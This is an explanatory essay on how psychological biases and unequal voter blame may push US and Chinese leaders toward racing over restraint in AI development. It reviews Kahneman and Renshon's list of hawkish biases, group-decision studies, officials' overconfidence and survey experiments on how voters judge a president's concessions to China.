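# Hawkish biases and unequal blame in leaders' choices about AI competition

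## The two errors a leader can make about a rival, and who is blamed for each

Governments competing over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all those of the United States and China, must repeatedly choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means accepting limits that bind both sides, such as a cap on the computing power that either may use to train a new system. Racing means building the most capable systems as fast as possible, whatever the rival does. A leader must guess whether the rival would honour the limits, and can err either by trusting a rival who cheats or by racing a rival who would have cooperated. One explanation of why governments race is that leaders expect harsher blame for the first error. On this view, leaders' psychology and domestic political pressures push AI strategy further toward confrontation than the evidence about the rival warrants.

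*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) defines hawks as leaders who favour coercive or confrontational strategies, and doves as leaders who favour cooperation and compromise. The terms describe a leaning, so a hawk can still sign a treaty. Ronald Reagan, for example, entered the White House as a hard-liner on the Soviet Union and left it as a strong supporter of arms control.

What follows from a leader's choice depends on what the rival would do under an agreement.

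| | The rival would keep the deal | The rival would break the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader accepts restraint** | Both sides hold back; no error | Being cheated |
| **The leader races** | Needless racing | Both sides race, and the leader was right to; no error |

A leader can be cheated, by accepting restraint with a rival who then breaks it, or can race needlessly against a rival who would have kept an agreement. Both errors are old concerns in the study of war. In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how wars begin, which a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes as similar in kind and opposite in substance. In both, a state adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the rival comply. In the spiral model, the state applies pressure and provokes a rival who mainly wanted security. In the deterrence model, the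 state tries appeasement and emboldens a rival who wanted more.

### Why blame may fall unequally

A rival's cheating, once discovered, has a date and a culprit, and there is usually a record of advisers or opponents who warned the leader against the deal. The harm from needless racing is harder to establish because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under an agreement, which nobody can observe. The money spent and the risks taken may be visible, but to show that they were needless, a critic has to show that the rival would have kept its word. Each leader can also blame the other, since both were racing.

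*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the same difficulty in how governments judge intelligence analysts. If an analyst forecasts the results of one policy and the government adopts another, the forecast cannot be checked. Some unsound forecasts even come true because policymakers act on them. A leader who races because he expects a rival to be hostile may provoke that hostility, which then seems to confirm the expectation. The paper also describes the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an analyst who overestimated an enemy replies that underestimating it would have been far worse. A leader who raced needlessly can use that defence, but one who was cheated by a rival cannot.

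Some experimental evidence suggests that one-sided feedback of this kind distorts judgement. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed people short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in a game played for money. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned a reward. In ordinary life, people find out when they trust someone who betrays them, but not when they withhold trust from someone who would have honoured it. Participants who were told how every stranger would have behaved, including those they had declined to trust, became less cynical than those who got one-sided feedback or none.

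People may also underestimate others as a precaution against serious mistakes. Fetchenhauer and colleagues, in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, propose this as a deeper cause alongside the feedback account, so both explanations may be true. Judging strangers in a video is very different from judging a rival government, about which a leader has an intelligence service and decades of history. But no intelligence service can report how a rival would have behaved under an agreement that was never made, and the voters who judge the leader rely on the same one-sided record.

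Needless racing can also come to light, when archives open or former officials talk. A race that ended in a serious AI accident would be tied to a visible event on a known date, though the leader could still argue that the rival would have caused an accident anyway. Cheating can also stay hidden, in which case it harms the country but the leader isn't blamed. The argument from visibility therefore requires only that cheating come to light more often than needless racing does, or sooner, while the leader can still lose office over it.

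If being cheated does more damage than the other error, voters have good reason to punish it more, so heavier punishment alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Here, "blame asymmetry" means the part of the difference in punishment that remains after accounting for the difference in harm.

### Misjudgement, punishment and policy

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The psychological claim is that leaders misjudge rivals in a hawkish direction. The political claim is that the public, or whoever else can remove a leader, punishes the two errors unequally. The claim about outcomes is that policy ends up more confrontational than the country's interest requires.

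The psychological claim comes from Kahneman and Renshon's *Hawkish Biases* (2009). They use "hawkish" to describe a tendency towards suspicion, hostility and aggression in a conflict, and towards less cooperation and trust when the two sides try to resolve it. They define a bias as an error that is more likely in one direction than the other, as judged by a knowledgeable observer with no stake in the matter. Suspicion is not in itself a bias, and they give the example of Europe in the 1930s, when too many politicians excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles.

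Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is one of the many biases Kahneman and Renshon list, and it bears directly on the two errors. Most people refuse a coin toss that would lose them $100 on one side and win them $200 on the other. In arms talks, Kahneman and Renshon argue, each government feels a 10% cut in its own arsenal as a loss and an equal cut in the rival's as a gain, so a fair exchange seems unfair to both. The prospect of betrayal makes this worse, because people expect especially severe regret if they trust an opponent who then exploits them, an outcome game theorists call the "sucker's payoff".

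A leader could have all these psychological failings and face no unequal punishment. An autocrat who overestimates a rival's hostility answers to no voters, and Goldfien argues that a leader's credibility with the public matters so much because voters can reward or punish leaders in elections. The political claim can also hold where the psychological one fails, since a leader who sees the rival accurately may still turn down a good deal for fear of the next election.

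The claim about outcomes depends least on the others. Lobbying by arms makers or ambitious agencies can make policy too confrontational even when leaders are unbiased and voters are fair. And biased leaders facing unfair voters may still choose well if the rival is so clearly trustworthy or treacherous that a moderate distortion does not change their decision.

### When restraint is the better choice

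A short piece of arithmetic shows how large a distortion has to be before it matters. Let p be the probability that the rival would cheat, C the cost to the country of being cheated, and R the cost of needless racing. Both costs are measured from the best choice the leader could have made against that rival, so the two boxes of the table without an error count as zero. Accepting restraint then has an expected cost of p × C, and racing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Restraint is better when

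p × C < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < R / (R + C).

The fraction on the right is a threshold. The leader should accept the deal if the probability that the rival would cheat is below it, and race if the probability is above it. Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If racing is the treatment and a rival who would cheat is the disease, then B is C, H is R, and the two formulas are identical.

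Suppose the chance of cheating is 30%. The table below compares the country's interest, the interest of a leader who looks only at blame, and the country's interest if being cheated really is the more harmful error. The units are arbitrary.

| Whose costs | Being cheated | Needless racing | Threshold | Expected cost of restraint | Expected cost of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
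| The country, equal harms | 100 | 100 | 50% | 30 | 70 | Restraint |
| The leader, unequal blame | 400 | 100 | 20% | 120 | 70 | Racing |
| The country, unequal harms | 400 | 100 | 20% | 120 | 70 | Racing |

In the first row, a deal serves the country well. The leader in the second row refuses it because voters would punish the leader four times as heavily for being cheated. The estimate of 30% is the same in every row, so the refusal doesn't come from misjudging the rival. A leader also need not be wholly selfish to refuse. One who gave the country's costs and the blame equal weight would add the first two rows, giving costs of 500 and 200 and a threshold of about 29%. That is just below the 30% estimate, so this leader would still refuse.

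The third row has the same numbers as the second but leads to the opposite conclusion. If being cheated would do four times the harm, then 20% is the correct threshold, and a leader who races at 30% is serving the country. There is no bias or blame asymmetry, because the punishment matches the harm. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell the two cases apart without a view on the actual values of C and R, which are sharply disputed for AI.

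*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) distinguishes errors of belief from errors of choice. Its example is a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing a dollar. Anyone who takes the bet will almost certainly lose, but taking it is still the right choice and requires no false belief about the odds. Similarly, a long record of needless races does not prove that leaders judged badly. If C is four times R and every rival has a 25% chance of cheating, the best policy is to race all of them, even though three out of four races will be needless.

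In Efferson and colleagues' model, behaviour changed most when costs went from equal to slightly unequal. The threshold formula follows the same pattern. If being cheated and needless racing start with equal weight, doubling the weight on being cheated lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, whereas going from four times the weight to five lowers it only from 20% to 17%. A modest blame asymmetry may therefore cause most of the harm that a severe one would. Loss aversion can also lower the threshold. A leader who felt being cheated as a loss, and needless racing only as a forgone gain, would move from 50% to 33% if losses weighed twice as much as gains.

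Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the error. The leader's expected punishment for each error is the punishment if it is discovered multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose that voters would punish either error equally, but would learn of cheating 80% of the time and of needless racing only 20% of the time. The leader then expects four times as much blame for trusting a rival that cheats as for racing needlessly, so the threshold is again 20%, even if no voter is a hawk.

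The rule makes simplifying assumptions that matter for AI agreements. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical version treats the probability of disease and the value of each outcome as independent, and that it applies when no further test is available. A government can often do more than choose on the information it has. Verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement, can lower both the chance of cheating and the damage it does before anyone finds out. The rule also covers only one decision. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two distrustful states that try to learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. When there is a later period, a limited trial of restraint can also help a leader learn whether the rival would keep a deal, which the leader would learn little about by racing. That is a reason to accept a small first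 agreement at a somewhat higher risk than the formula allows.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the psychological claim has to concern beliefs. If leaders put the chance of cheating at 30% across many rivals and far fewer than 30% turn out to be cheats, their beliefs lean hawkish. This is hard to test because, when no deal is made, no one can see whether the rival would have cheated. Kahneman and Renshon concede that no one can prove a bias was at fault in any given decision, and they ask historians to look instead for records of what leaders believed, desired or feared at the time. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policymakers draw the wrong inferences about the other side's motives. A historian needs documents from both governments to establish that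 in a particular case. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by fixing the right answer in advance, but their participants are not leaders.

Testing the political claim requires comparing how leaders are punished for each error. Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, analyzed how long leaders stayed in office, using data from 1950 to 1990. He found strong evidence that leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got none in return were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line. This is good evidence that being cheated, or at least rebuffed, is politically dangerous for a leader. It doesn't establish that the two errors are blamed unequally, because the leaders who took a harder line include those who were right to do so as well as those who raced unnecessarily, and because some of the punishment may have been proportionate to real harm. A survey experiment can come closer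 by describing both errors, with equal damage, to randomly chosen groups of voters.

Evidence must show that those pressures affect leaders' decisions. If fear of blame drives policy, leaders whom voters cannot easily punish should accept deals that more vulnerable leaders refuse. Consistent with this, Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may pursue diplomacy with rivals when comfortably ahead in the polls. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that a leader privately judged a deal to be in the country's interest but rejected it for fear of the reaction at home.

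Changing how a country punishes its leaders may not improve their judgement either. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons but make different errors. One tolerates many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another tolerates many misses to avoid a false alarm, and the third weighs the two equally. Unless accountability improves how people gather or interpret information, it can only change the mix of mistakes, and at either extreme the forecasts become little better than guesses. Harsher punishment for being cheated would thus lead to fewer betrayals but more needless races, and a leader who feared betrayal enough would race almost regardless of the intelligence.

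## Kahneman and Renshon's list of hawkish biases, and later tests of it

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon published "Why Hawks Win", a short article in *Foreign Policy*. They had noticed that nearly all the recently discovered biases in human judgement seemed to push people in a conflict toward hawkish choices. The article caused some controversy, and they restated the idea at greater length in a 2009 chapter. They imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, and argue that the usual biases will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. The hawk may still be right, and the leader may still side with the dove, but hawks will win more of these arguments than they would with an unbiased listener.

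The chapter covers seven biases.

| Bias | The error | How it can help a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | People overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects | Each side expects to win, so neither sees much need to settle |
| Fundamental attribution error | People explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances | A rival's hostile act seems to reveal its true nature |
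| Illusion of transparency | People overestimate how well others can read their intentions | A government that means no harm does too little to reassure its rival |
| Loss aversion | People weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | Each side's own concessions feel larger than the ones it receives |
| Risk seeking in losses | People gamble to avoid a certain loss | The losing side fights on |
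| Pseudo-certainty | People treat an outcome that is certain only under some condition as simply certain | Planning starts from the assumption that war will come |
| Reactive devaluation | People value a proposal less because a rival made it | Leaders turn down fair offers |

### How the biases could spoil an agreement

A leader considering an agreement has to judge why the rival behaves as it does. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave participants short essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked them to estimate what each writer really thought. Even participants who knew the writer had been assigned a side treated the essay as a guide to the writer's own opinion. Later work found that the error depends on who is being judged, with people attributing good behaviour to character in someone they like and to circumstances in someone they dislike. Interviews with political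 activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria showed the same pattern in their views of their adversaries.

This would make it hard for a rival to earn trust by keeping its word. A suspicious leader would assume that a rival who complied for years had no choice, but would take a single violation as proof of bad faith. Kahneman and Renshon point out that the hawk then seems right whether or not the rival yields. Thinking harder about the rival's motives may not reduce the suspicion. In one study they cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them.

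The illusion of transparency can lead leaders to overestimate how clearly a rival sees their intentions. During the Korean War, American-led United Nations forces advanced toward the Yalu River, on China's border. Dean Acheson, then US Secretary of State, later insisted that Chinese leaders must have known those forces meant them no harm. China had warned that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel, and it sent almost 800,000 soldiers. A government that regards its own AI programme as defensive could likewise assume that its rivals see it that way.

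Loss aversion leads both sides to demand more for what they give up in a deal. Kahneman and two economists demonstrated the effect by giving coffee mugs to half of a class. The students who had a mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. In arms talks, each government is like a mug owner with its own weapons. But the effect disappears for goods that people hold to trade, and experienced traders show little of it even for their own possessions. A government should therefore find it easier to give up a system it built as a bargaining chip than one it built to use.

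Anticipated regret at being cheated adds to this reluctance, and may lead a leader to avoid any agreement that leaves room for cheating, even when the odds are good. This regret doesn't depend on voters, as blame does, so it can also influence an autocrat. Like blame, it may be weaker for racing needlessly than for being cheated, because a leader seldom learns that a race was needless.

### Pseudo-certainty and the Sinai

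Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky demonstrated pseudo-certainty with two lotteries. The first has two stages, with a 75% chance that the game ends at once with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before the game starts, players choose either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, which they get only if they reach the second stage. In this lottery, 74% of people chose the sure $30. The other lottery has a single stage and offers either a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Here 58% preferred the $45. Yet the options in both lotteries have the same odds and prizes, since an 80% chance of $45 after a 25% chance of reaching the second stage is a 20% chance overall. The word "sure" apparently led people to forget that they would probably never reach the second stage.

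Kahneman and Renshon see the same error in Israel's debate over the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured in 1967 and which Egypt wanted back. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be immensely valuable in a war because it kept Arab armies away from Israel's borders. That was true, but it mattered only if there was a war, and returning the Sinai might make war less likely. The danger that Israel should have been weighing was

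P(Israel loses a war) = P(war breaks out) × P(Israel loses, if war breaks out).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel faced a 50% chance of war if it kept the Sinai and a 10% chance if it returned it, but that its chance of losing a war was 10% with the territory and 20% without it. Keeping the Sinai would then carry a 5% risk of defeat (50% × 10%), and returning it a 2% risk (10% × 20%). Someone who looked only at the chance of losing a war would conclude that returning the Sinai doubled the danger, when it actually reduced it by more than half.

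Israel agreed to return the Sinai in the Camp David Accords of 1978. Kahneman and Renshon write that decades of peace since then strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bad gamble can still turn out well. Since Israel made the concession, the case shows at most that the hawks' argument was tempting. The same form of argument applies to AI. "If they cheat, we will fall behind for good" may be true, but how much weight to give it depends on how likely the rival is to cheat.

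### When a rival's offer deserves suspicion

The evidence for reactive devaluation comes closest to a real negotiation. Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel. In the same work, pro-Israeli Americans thought a hypothetical proposal favoured the Palestinians if they believed Palestinians had written it, but found it evenhanded if they believed Israelis had. Jewish hawks in Israel also judged a proposal bad for Israel when they thought it came from Yitzhak Rabin's dovish government.

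These results show that the name on a proposal changes how people judge it, but it is less clear that the change is a mistake. A rival knows its own plans and proposes terms that suit it, so the fact that it made an offer is evidence about the terms. Suppose a leader thinks a draft treaty has a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would hurt his country, and that the rival is twice as likely to propose a flawed draft as a sound one. When he learns that the rival wrote it, he should raise his estimate to about 46%, even if he has no bias against the rival. The inference is strongest when the terms are vague or technical, because the reader then has to guess how they would work in practice, and an AI agreement would probably contain many such terms.

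But the fact that a rival made an offer can also count in its favour, because a rival who wants a deal has more reason to keep it. The терms may therefore look worse and compliance more likely. A leader who concludes only that the terms are worse is too suspicious. The greater chance of compliance matters little when one side's gain is always the other's loss, but much more when both sides could gain from restraint.

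Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary of offers from untrustworthy sources, and argue only that leaders are warier than an unbiased observer would be. The experiment can't establish this, because that would require knowing how much worse rivals' proposals tend to be than they look, and therefore how much to discount them. Of the seven biases, reactive devaluation is the most obviously relevant to arms talks, but it is also one of the hardest to distinguish from good judgement.

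### Could the same biases favour doves?

Kahneman and Renshon admit that hindsight may have coloured their view of past disasters. In a blog post, *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that they did too little about it. Caplan, who describes himself as probably much more dovish than either of them, thinks they should have asked of each bias whether it could also make people dovish, and whether it does. Their chapter contains some of the material needed to do this.

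Of the biases on the list, positive illusions have the best evidence from a setting that resembles conflict. Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play a six-round war game in which each ran a country and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players generally overestimated how well they would do, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. Other research has found that overconfident negotiators concede less and reach deadlock more often. But Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that in a tense situation short of war, leaders can also be too optimistic about reaching a peaceful settlement. In an AI race, overconfidence might lead a government to reject limits because it expects to win, or to accept weak ones because it expects to get along with its rival.

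The attribution error reinforces a leader's existing attitude. Kahneman and Renshon say it favours hawks where hostility and suspicion already exist. A leader who liked a rival would instead excuse its bad behaviour as a response to circumstances, much as European politicians excused Hitler's in the 1930s.

Loss aversion favors the status quo, which may be peaceful. When Harvard University added new health plans, existing employees tended to keep the plan they had, while new employees chose more freely from the same options. Without a treaty, loss aversion makes each concession feel like a loss. Once a treaty is in force, loss aversion should help preserve it, because giving up the treaty would feel like a loss.

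Risk seeking in losses may also favor a deal. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain. In a war, the gamble is usually to fight on. But for a government that believes it is bound to lose an AI race, the gamble might be an agreement with a rival it doesn't trust. Doves can use pseudo-certainty too. The warning "A nuclear war would destroy us both" describes what would happen if war came but leaves out how likely war is. The other two biases are harder to use in favor of peace. Reactive devaluation makes any proposal seem worse because it comes from a rival, and the illusion of transparency mostly leaves peaceful governments looking more threatening than they are.

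The case for a hawkish bias is therefore stronger for rivals who already distrust each other and have no agreement to lose than for foreign policy in general. Most of the seven biases on the list favour hawks when rivals are in that position, but in other settings several would protect an existing peace or encourage misplaced trust.

Caplan also faults the list for omitting social desirability bias, the tendency to prefer whatever sounds admirable. He notes that standing up for one's country sounds better than swallowing one's pride to avoid a damaging conflict. This bias would also favour hawks, and it would affect what leaders and voters are willing to say aloud as much as what they believe.

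Kahneman and Renshon make only modest claims for their pattern. They noticed it by chance while drawing up a list, have found no deep reason for it, and don't claim that it holds without exception. Most of their evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, such as those on mugs and lotteries, and they assume that the biases found there are general features of the mind. They doubt that psychology can predict or fully explain what national leaders do. They offer the biases as patterns to look for in past decisions, and compare them to the images that tissue specialists study in order to recognise cancer cells under a microscope.

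### Whether groups correct the errors

Leaders rarely decide alone, and some critics of psychological explanations have argued that individual biases might cancel out or change form in a group. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* with three large group experiments on reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses and the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that people meant the harm they caused. The experiments included both hierarchical and flat groups.

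Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, and neither group structure reduced the biases significantly. More diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissent. The experiments replicated two of Kahneman and Renshon's biases in a foreign policy setting, and discussion did not remove them. They do not show that people lean toward hawkishness overall, because Kertzer and colleagues chose biases that earlier researchers had linked to it. The experiments also could not reproduce all the conditions of a real decision, such as months of staff work or advisers who have known each other for decades.

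Historical records can fill part of that gap. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected the records of 2,685 meetings in which American presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with their advisers between 1947 and 1988. The researchers could not survey the 1,134 people who spoke, so they estimated how hawkish each one was from biographical details such as party, education and military service. They based these estimates on Cold War surveys in which foreign policy elites answered questions about force and diplomacy.

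Hawks and doves gave presidents different advice. Within an administration, the most hawkish speakers devoted about 76% less of their remarks to diplomacy than the least hawkish did. Doves also talked more about the adversary's interests. A president surrounded by hawks would therefore hear less about the pressures on a rival, and someone prone to the attribution error needs that information.

The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how much that person spoke. Moving from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish raised the expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting from 0.125 to 0.406, with other factors held constant. The president's own hawkishness barely changed this number, from 0.252 to 0.257.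 But the data cover only eight presidents, so one unusual case can have a large effect. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, scored as fairly dovish, yet his administration made many conflictual decisions.

Presidents choose whom to appoint and whom to invite to meetings, so a president who already planned to get tough might have chosen hawks. The researchers controlled for the agenda and for differences between administrations. They also found a similar pattern when they ignored the meetings and compared the hawkishness of the most senior advisers with how often the United States became involved in military disputes. These results make it less likely that presidents simply picked advisers who would agree with them, but they can't rule that out as an experiment would.

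Jost and colleagues showed that it matters who advises a president, but they didn't test whether hawks are more persuasive than they deserve to be. That would require comparing how far a hawk and an equally committed dove move the same president, and they estimated one overall trend from dovish groups to hawkish ones. They also didn't judge which decisions were mistakes, and a president who followed hawkish advice and took a harder line may have been right to do so.

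### What officials get wrong about uncertainty

The accuracy of officials' judgements is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all of them studying at advanced military colleges. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. This produced 63,130 judgements.

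The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Friedman measured accuracy by the squared gap between each estimate and the truth, and by this measure 68% of the officials would have done better by answering "50%" to every question.

The officials also leaned toward false positives, meaning they were too ready to believe false statements. To check that the wording of the questions wasn't responsible, Friedman randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of each question. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they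 added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the questions.

This is a bias toward whichever statement people are asked to judge, whether or not it concerns a threat. The result suggests that if one group of officials estimated the chance that a rival would cheat on an AI agreement, and another group estimated the chance that it would comply, both estimates would tend to be too high. The bias becomes hawkish when officials keep asking whether the rival is cheating and seldom ask whether it is complying. Friedman suggests that it may contribute both to exaggerated fears of a threat and to each side's overconfidence that it can win a war.

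Brief training improved officials' scores. Some officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. These officials averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read this (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. They would still have done better by answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.250.

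Greater caution does not necessarily favour doves. An official who puts the chance of cheating at 90% should usually lower that estimate, but one who puts it at 10% should usually raise it, perhaps to around 30%. After that increase, a leader who would refuse any deal with more than a 20% risk of cheating would reject a deal they would otherwise have accepted.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials put more effort into real decisions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, so professional procedures may sometimes correct overconfidence or even overcorrect it. Friedman acknowledges that the survey results can't be assumed to hold in Beijing, because China does not send officials to these colleges. Positive illusions may also vary between cultures. In a study Kahneman and Renshon cite, Japanese participants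 were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians. Most of the research on hawkish biases therefore describes only one side of the competition between the United States and China.

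## How voters judge a president who makes a concession to China

It is in some ways easier to test whether voters punish leaders unequally than whether leaders misjudge their rivals, because researchers can show different groups of voters the same decision and change one detail at a time. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran such a test in April and May 2017 on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans.

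Participants read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027. The researchers varied his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. Everyone then read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flashpoint. In half of the stories, the president made a conciliatory gesture, removing troops from the Arctic and cancelling military exercises there. In the other half, he kept the status quo. Participants said whether they approved of how he was doing his job and answered questions about their reasons. Finally, they learned that China had either responded to the gesture with friendship or taken advantage of it, and they rated the president again.

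The gesture was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Disapproval was 35 percentage points higher for a dove who made the gesture than for a dove who kept to the status quo. The same difference for a hawk was 12 points, so the hawk's advantage was 23 points. Each president is compared with one of the same reputation because voters may like hawks and doves to different degrees before either acts.

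| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the gesture | Disapproval up 35 points | Disapproval up 12 points |
| China takes advantage | Punished more heavily | Punished |
| China responds with friendship | Still penalised | Rewarded |

The bottom row is the most surprising because a dove who trusted China and turned out to be right still lost support, while a hawk who did the same gained some. No president became more popular in any other situation in the experiment.

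Suppose a president cares only about approval. Let G be the support a hawk gains if China reciprocates his gesture, L the support he loses if China takes advantage of it, and p the chance that China takes advantage. The gesture raises his expected support if p × L < (1 − p) × G, or p < G / (G + L). With invented values of 5 points for G and 15 for L, the hawk should make the gesture if the risk of exploitation is below 25%. A dove loses support in both cases, so he would do better to leave the troops where they are even if he were certain of China's good faith.

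In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) report a series of these experiments and conclude that hawks are better placed domestically to begin a reconciliation, whether or not it succeeds. A real president may benefit less than the fictional one in the experiment, because participants learned the fictional president's reputation from a short description, while voters already have strong feelings about a real president and his party. In May 2018, a month before Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Singapore, Mattes and Weeks predicted that Trump would lose less support from a failed summit than Barack Obama would have. In a companion article, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued that Trump could not count on a hawk's advantage.

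### Why a hawk's concession is more convincing

The experiments support two explanations. Voters are more confident that a conciliatory policy serves the national interest when a hawk pursues it, and they are more likely to see a hawk who makes a concession as a moderate.

The first explanation depends on voters knowing less than their leaders. In Goldfien's account, a president has specialist advisers and classified information, so voters have to infer from his actions what he knows about the rival. Voters learn little when a dove proposes a deal, because he likes cooperation anyway. A hawk would rather avoid a deal, so if he proposes one, voters conclude that he must have a good reason.

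The size of this effect can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that China would keep an agreement, and believe that the president knows whether it would. They expect a dove to propose a deal every time China is trustworthy and 80% of the time when it isn't. They expect a hawk to propose one half of the time when China is trustworthy and 5% of the time when it isn't. Once the president proposes a deal, voters should revise their estimate that China would comply as follows:

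- If the president is a dove, (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%.
- If the president is a hawk, (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 91%.

The voters in this example are not biased or unfair. They have good reason to be more sceptical of the dove, and they may reasonably suspect that a dove who was cheated had taken less care. The result can still be bad for the country. The dove proposes every deal that China would keep but struggles to convince voters. They believe the hawk because he is reluctant to make deals, but that reluctance also leads him to propose only half of the ones China would keep.

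One historical example is Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. He was so hard-line that *Time* called him a "superhawk" when he was elected in 1977. According to a historian whom Goldfien quotes, Israelis reasoned that if Begin could accept such concessions despite his beliefs, there must be no alternative. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David Accords, 75% of the Israeli public supported them.

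But this explanation can't account for all of the dove's penalty. The dove in the experiment lost support even when China responded with friendship and voters no longer had to guess whether the president had misjudged it. The second explanation may help here. A concession makes a hawk look more moderate, but it confirms that a dove is as dovish as people thought. Voters who worry about what a dove will concede next may rate him lower even after a success.

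In Schultz's model of two distrustful states, voters' judgment of a leader who risks cooperation depends on the rival's response. If the rival cheats in the first period, voters learn that it is an enemy and want a tough leader for the second. A hawk is already tough, but a dove may lose office to a tougher opponent. If the rival cooperates, voters want a leader who can build on the success, and a hawk who took the risk has shown that he can.

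The most extreme hawks never risk making the first move, so a moderate hawk is best placed to make it. Schultz also notes that diplomacy moves a leader from a hawkish party toward the political centre, where the leader may win over the typical voter. Doves, by contrast, may take harder positions to avoid looking soft. Goldfien adds that elected doves often have reason to appoint hawkish advisers to improve their public image. Jost and colleagues studied records of presidential meetings and found that more hawkish groups of advisers were associated with more conflictual decisions, which suggests that such appointments have a downside.

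### The missing comparison with needless racing

In the 2017 experiment, the alternative to conciliation was keeping to the status quo. A president who chose it didn't send more troops or start an arms race, and participants didn't find out whether China would have responded well to a gesture. The study therefore tested how voters judge a leader who trusts a rival that then cooperates or cheats, but it did not test how they judge a leader who escalates against a rival that would have cooperated. Voters might disapprove of such escalation even more than of a failed concession.

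Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked members of the British public to judge how their government had dealt with a country that was acquiring nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten British security. In some versions of the experiment the government offered an inducement to change the country's behaviour, and in others it took a more hawkish approach. Successful policies were generally more popular than unsuccessful ones, but participants were more sympathetic to a hawkish policy that failed than to an inducement that failed. Davies and Johns think this helps explain why governments avoid offering inducements.

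This is the most direct experimental evidence here that voters forgive hawkish failures more easily, but it doesn't show a blame asymmetry, for two reasons. First, a government that offers an inducement in vain may lose more than one whose pressure fails, because it has given something up, and some of the extra punishment could reflect that loss. Second, a hawkish policy that fails to change a rival's behaviour is different from needless racing. The target in the experiment may have been determined to get nuclear weapons whatever Britain did, so the hard line may have been ineffective without wasting a chance of agreement.

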